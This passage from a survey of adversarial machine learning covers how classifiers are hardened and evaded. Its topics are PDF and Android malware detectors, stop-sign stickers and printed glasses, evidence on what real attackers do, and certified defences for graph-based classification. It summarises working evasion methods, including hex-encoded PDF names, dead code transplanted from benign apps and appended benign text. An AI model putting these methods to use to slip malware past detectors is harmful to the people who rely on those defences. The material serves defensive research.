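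| Detector | Original | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on real files | Retrained on vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFrate features, numerical | 2% | 100% | 96% | not defined |
| PDFrate features, binary | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

Training on vectors was enough to protect the detectors that used PDFrate's features from real attacks, but it left SL2013 and Hidost vulnerable to many of them. It also made the detectors less accurate on ordinary files, especially at very low false-alarm rates.

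The binary PDFrate detector withstood EvadeML without retraining. A likely reason is that adding pages to a file that already has one changes the page count but not whether the file contains a page.

### Features that the attacker needs

The vector attack can delete anything, including the object that makes the malicious code run. It therefore trains the detector on vectors that no working malware could have. Tong and colleagues corrected this by identifying conserved features, which an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malicious behaviour. They found them by experiment:

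1. Take a malicious file and delete the object at one path. If the file still behaves maliciously in the virtual machine, that path isn't conserved. Repeat this for every path.
2. For each path that remains, replace its object with one from a benign file and test again. If the file still works, the path isn't conserved.
3. Combine the results from many malicious files. Drop a feature, along with any features that depend on it, if at least three times as many files can do without it as need it.

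This left 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 of Hidost's 961, and 4 of the 135 in the binary PDFrate detector. Four of SL2013's eight involve JavaScript, which carries the attack in many malicious files. Another is the presence of pages, which doesn't indicate whether a file is malicious. Statistical feature selection can't find such features reliably, because it picks features that differ between malicious and benign files rather than features that malware needs. When Tong and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three of those selected were conserved.

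They then repeated the training on vectors but did not let the attacker change the conserved features. This raised SL2013's resistance to EvadeML from 62% to 87%, and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. It also recovered much of the accuracy on ordinary files that the first version had lost.

A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features withstood EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware even when it raised false alarms on 4% of benign files. The conserved features are more useful for limiting what the simulated attacker can change than as a detector's only inputs.

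Resistance also depends on which features the defence protects. Protecting only those that involve JavaScript raised SL2013's resistance to 100%, better than protecting all eight, but Hidost's reached only 53%.

Retraining on EvadeML gave high scores in the table partly because EvadeML was also the test. Against other attacks, the results often reversed. MalGAN, a method that only adds features to malware, evaded most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML every time. It never evaded those trained on vectors with conserved features fixed. (Tong and colleagues ran MalGAN on vectors, on the grounds that adding the corresponding objects to a file is easy.)

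Another attack disguised names such as "/JavaScript" by writing their letters as hexadecimal codes, which PDF readers decode but the PDFrate software did not. This hid the conserved features, so a detector that used only those features failed on every file. The binary detector trained on vectors with those features fixed still caught 98% of the files, because it had also learned to use other evidence.

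In these tests, a rough model of many possible changes, corrected with a few facts about PDF files, protected classifiers better than an exact copy of one real attack. Šrndić and Laskov's results with anticipated attacks agree. But both studies concern PDF malware, and Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for binary data.

### What a real attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on attacks that alter real objects:

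- The attacker must have a way to make the change automatically, such as adding code to a program.
- The object must keep its function or meaning. Malware must still do harm, and a sentence must still say the same thing.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive ordinary processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features, η, so the final vector is x + δ + η instead of x + δ. Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of 1.2, and the attacker wants to add a feature with weight −1.5, which should lower the score to −0.3. But the code that produces the feature also needs a permission with weight 0.5 and a function call with weight −0.1. The score ends at 0.1, and the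 detector still catches the app.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that describe realistic vectors. A certificate that no vector in a perturbation set evades the detector therefore also covers every file whose vector lies in that set. A feature-space attack may not lead to a real one, because its vector may not correspond to any working file. A real attack is guaranteed if the attacker can also produce every allowed vector exactly, as with the pixels of a digital image.

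"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" (2020) describes white-box attacks on the Android detector Drebin and its hardened version, Sec-SVM, to show that the constraints on altering a real app don't make malware detectors safe. The attack program cuts working pieces of code out of benign apps and records all the features each piece brings with it. It then adds the pieces that lower the malicious app's score most, until the detector labels the app benign. The added code never runs because it sits behind a condition that is always false, but software inspecting the code can't easily detect this.

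The attack succeeded on every malicious app that the detectors had caught, excluding those that crashed the code-transplanting software. Making one evasive app took a few minutes on average. Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features but didn't stop it.

Realistic attacks take more computation to generate than unrealistic ones, so defenders would like to train on the unrealistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested this for text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. Unrealistic examples hardened the models only under specific conditions, and how well they worked differed between the three tasks, so a defender can't assume that a result for one task holds for another.

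### Printed pictures and road signs

An attacker can set every pixel of an image file, but has much less control over what a camera records. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images and photographed them with a mobile phone, without carefully controlling the light, angle or distance. At ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about two thirds of the images made with FGSM still fooled the Inception v3 network. Iterated attacks survived less well, probably because printing and photographing destroyed their subtler patterns.

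Attacks on objects have to work from many viewpoints. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) optimised black and white stickers for a stop sign over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. A neural network classified the sign with the stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of the photographs taken in stationary tests, and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. The researchers had trained this network and knew its parameters. It classified pictures of signs, whereas a real car must also find the sign and can combine information from many frames.

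The printed glasses that fooled a face-recognition system had to meet similar conditions. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the glasses' designers used only colours that a printer can reproduce, made the pattern smooth enough to pass for ordinary frames, and made the attack work when the wearer's head turned. The attack could still fail in some lighting or at some distances from the camera.

Stickers and glasses change a small area of the image heavily, while the usual ℓ∞ limit allows a slight change to every pixel. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2020), Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik found that PGD training and randomised smoothing gave very limited protection against sticker and glasses attacks. Training against an attacker who places a small rectangle anywhere in the image worked much better, even when the glasses and stickers weren't rectangular.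 As with the PDF detectors, the simulated attack didn't have to copy the real one, but it had to allow the same kind of change.

### What actual attackers do

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, looked for evidence of what criminals do. They could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to create a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). They found simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped company logos, in phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector.

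Many supposed real-world cases were also research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases collected mainly by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked working systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them. In 2019, for instance, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance's commercial detector by appending text from a computer game, as spammers had once added good words.

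Little had changed by May 2026, when *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited the 2023 finding about gradients. It argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical, because outsiders can't see the model or query it freely and the features constrain each other. It describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical. The paper uses this argument to support doing without expensive defences, so its case is stronger if the threat is small.

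The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because defenders can't tell from an altered file how its author chose the changes, and they may never notice a successful evasion. Attackers also don't need direct access to the model's gradients. Šrndić and Laskov did almost as well with a substitute model, and EvadeML succeeded without any gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing an attacker who uses gradients to choose promising changes with one who tries nearby variants at random and keeps the best. Real incidents therefore suggest that criminals use simple methods, but not that classifiers are safe from evasion.

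### When one change affects several labels

FDROP and PGD training attack each point separately, which is not enough when a classifier uses one point to label another. Some classifiers do this, a method called collective classification, because linked points often have the same label. For example, spam pages link to other spam pages, and fake accounts follow each other.

Suppose that three spam pages, A, B and C, form a chain in which B links to both A and C. The classifier first computes some evidence from each page's own text, and then gives each page the score

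own evidence + ½ · (sum of its neighbours' evidence).

A positive score means spam. The attacker may edit one page, which lowers that page's evidence by 2. The table shows two sets of pages:

| Evidence for A, B, C | Page edited | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 1, 0.4 | none | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.4, 1, 0.4 | A | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
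| 0.4, 1, 0.4 | B | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 3 |
| 1, 0.9, 1 | none | 1.45 | 1.9 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 1, 0.9, 1 | A | −0.55 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 1, 0.9, 1 | B | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.45 | 1 |

(Editing C has the same effect as editing A, with the two pages' scores swapped.)

With the first set of pages, editing B changes all three labels. A defender who ignored the links would expect one edited page to cause at most one mistake. With the second set, looking at each label separately has the opposite effect and makes the attacker seem too strong. Each page can lose its spam label if the attacker edits that page, so the separate worst cases add up to three mistakes. But the attacker may edit only one page, and no single edit changes more than one label. If Lᵢ(δ) is the loss on page i after a change δ to the whole network, then

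max over δ of Σᵢ Lᵢ(δ) ≤ Σᵢ max over δ of Lᵢ(δ),

and with the second set, counting mistakes, the left side is 1 and the right side is 3. The attacker has to consider the whole network at once, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly when several edits are allowed.

### Attacks and defences for linked data

Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, trained a classifier against an attacker who could change a fixed number of binary features across a whole network of linked data points. They used an associative Markov network, a model that chooses all the labels together and favours the same label for linked points. As with FDROP, duality turned the game into a single convex quadratic program. In their experiments, their classifier was more accurate than both a collective classifier trained without an attacker and classifiers that ignored the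 links.

An attacker may also be able to change the links, for instance by making a fake account follow real ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner and colleagues (2018) attacked graph neural networks, which compute each point's label from its own features and those of its neighbours. Changing a few links or features greatly reduced accuracy on the targeted points, even when the attacker could change only other points near the targets. In many of the experiments, they retrained the network on the altered graph, so those attacks were poisoning attacks as well as evasion attacks.

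*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) did the same for older collective classification methods and included tests on a large Twitter network. The attack worked without access to the true parameters, the training data or the complete graph, and it transferred to graph neural networks.

Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, trained an associative Markov network to withstand changes to its links. Finding the most damaging set of changes is a hard integer problem, so they relaxed it and used duality to get a convex upper bound on the loss under attack. They also proved a limit on how far the resulting solution can be from the best one. In their experiments, the method was much more robust than leading deep-learning methods and lost little accuracy on unaltered data.

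Links can also help the defender, as the second set of pages shows. No page is safe from every edit, so separate certificates would protect none of them, but any one edit leaves at least two of the three labels correct. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023), which Schuchardt and colleagues first presented in 2021, uses this idea to prove at least how many predictions in a graph will survive an attack. In a graph neural network, a change affects only points within a few links of it, so an attacker with a limited number of changes can't do the most damage everywhere at once. The method combines weak certificates for single points into a much stronger one for the whole graph.

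The stronger guarantee requires the classifier to make all its predictions from the same version of the graph. If the attacker can change the graph between one prediction and the next, each point needs its own certificate again.
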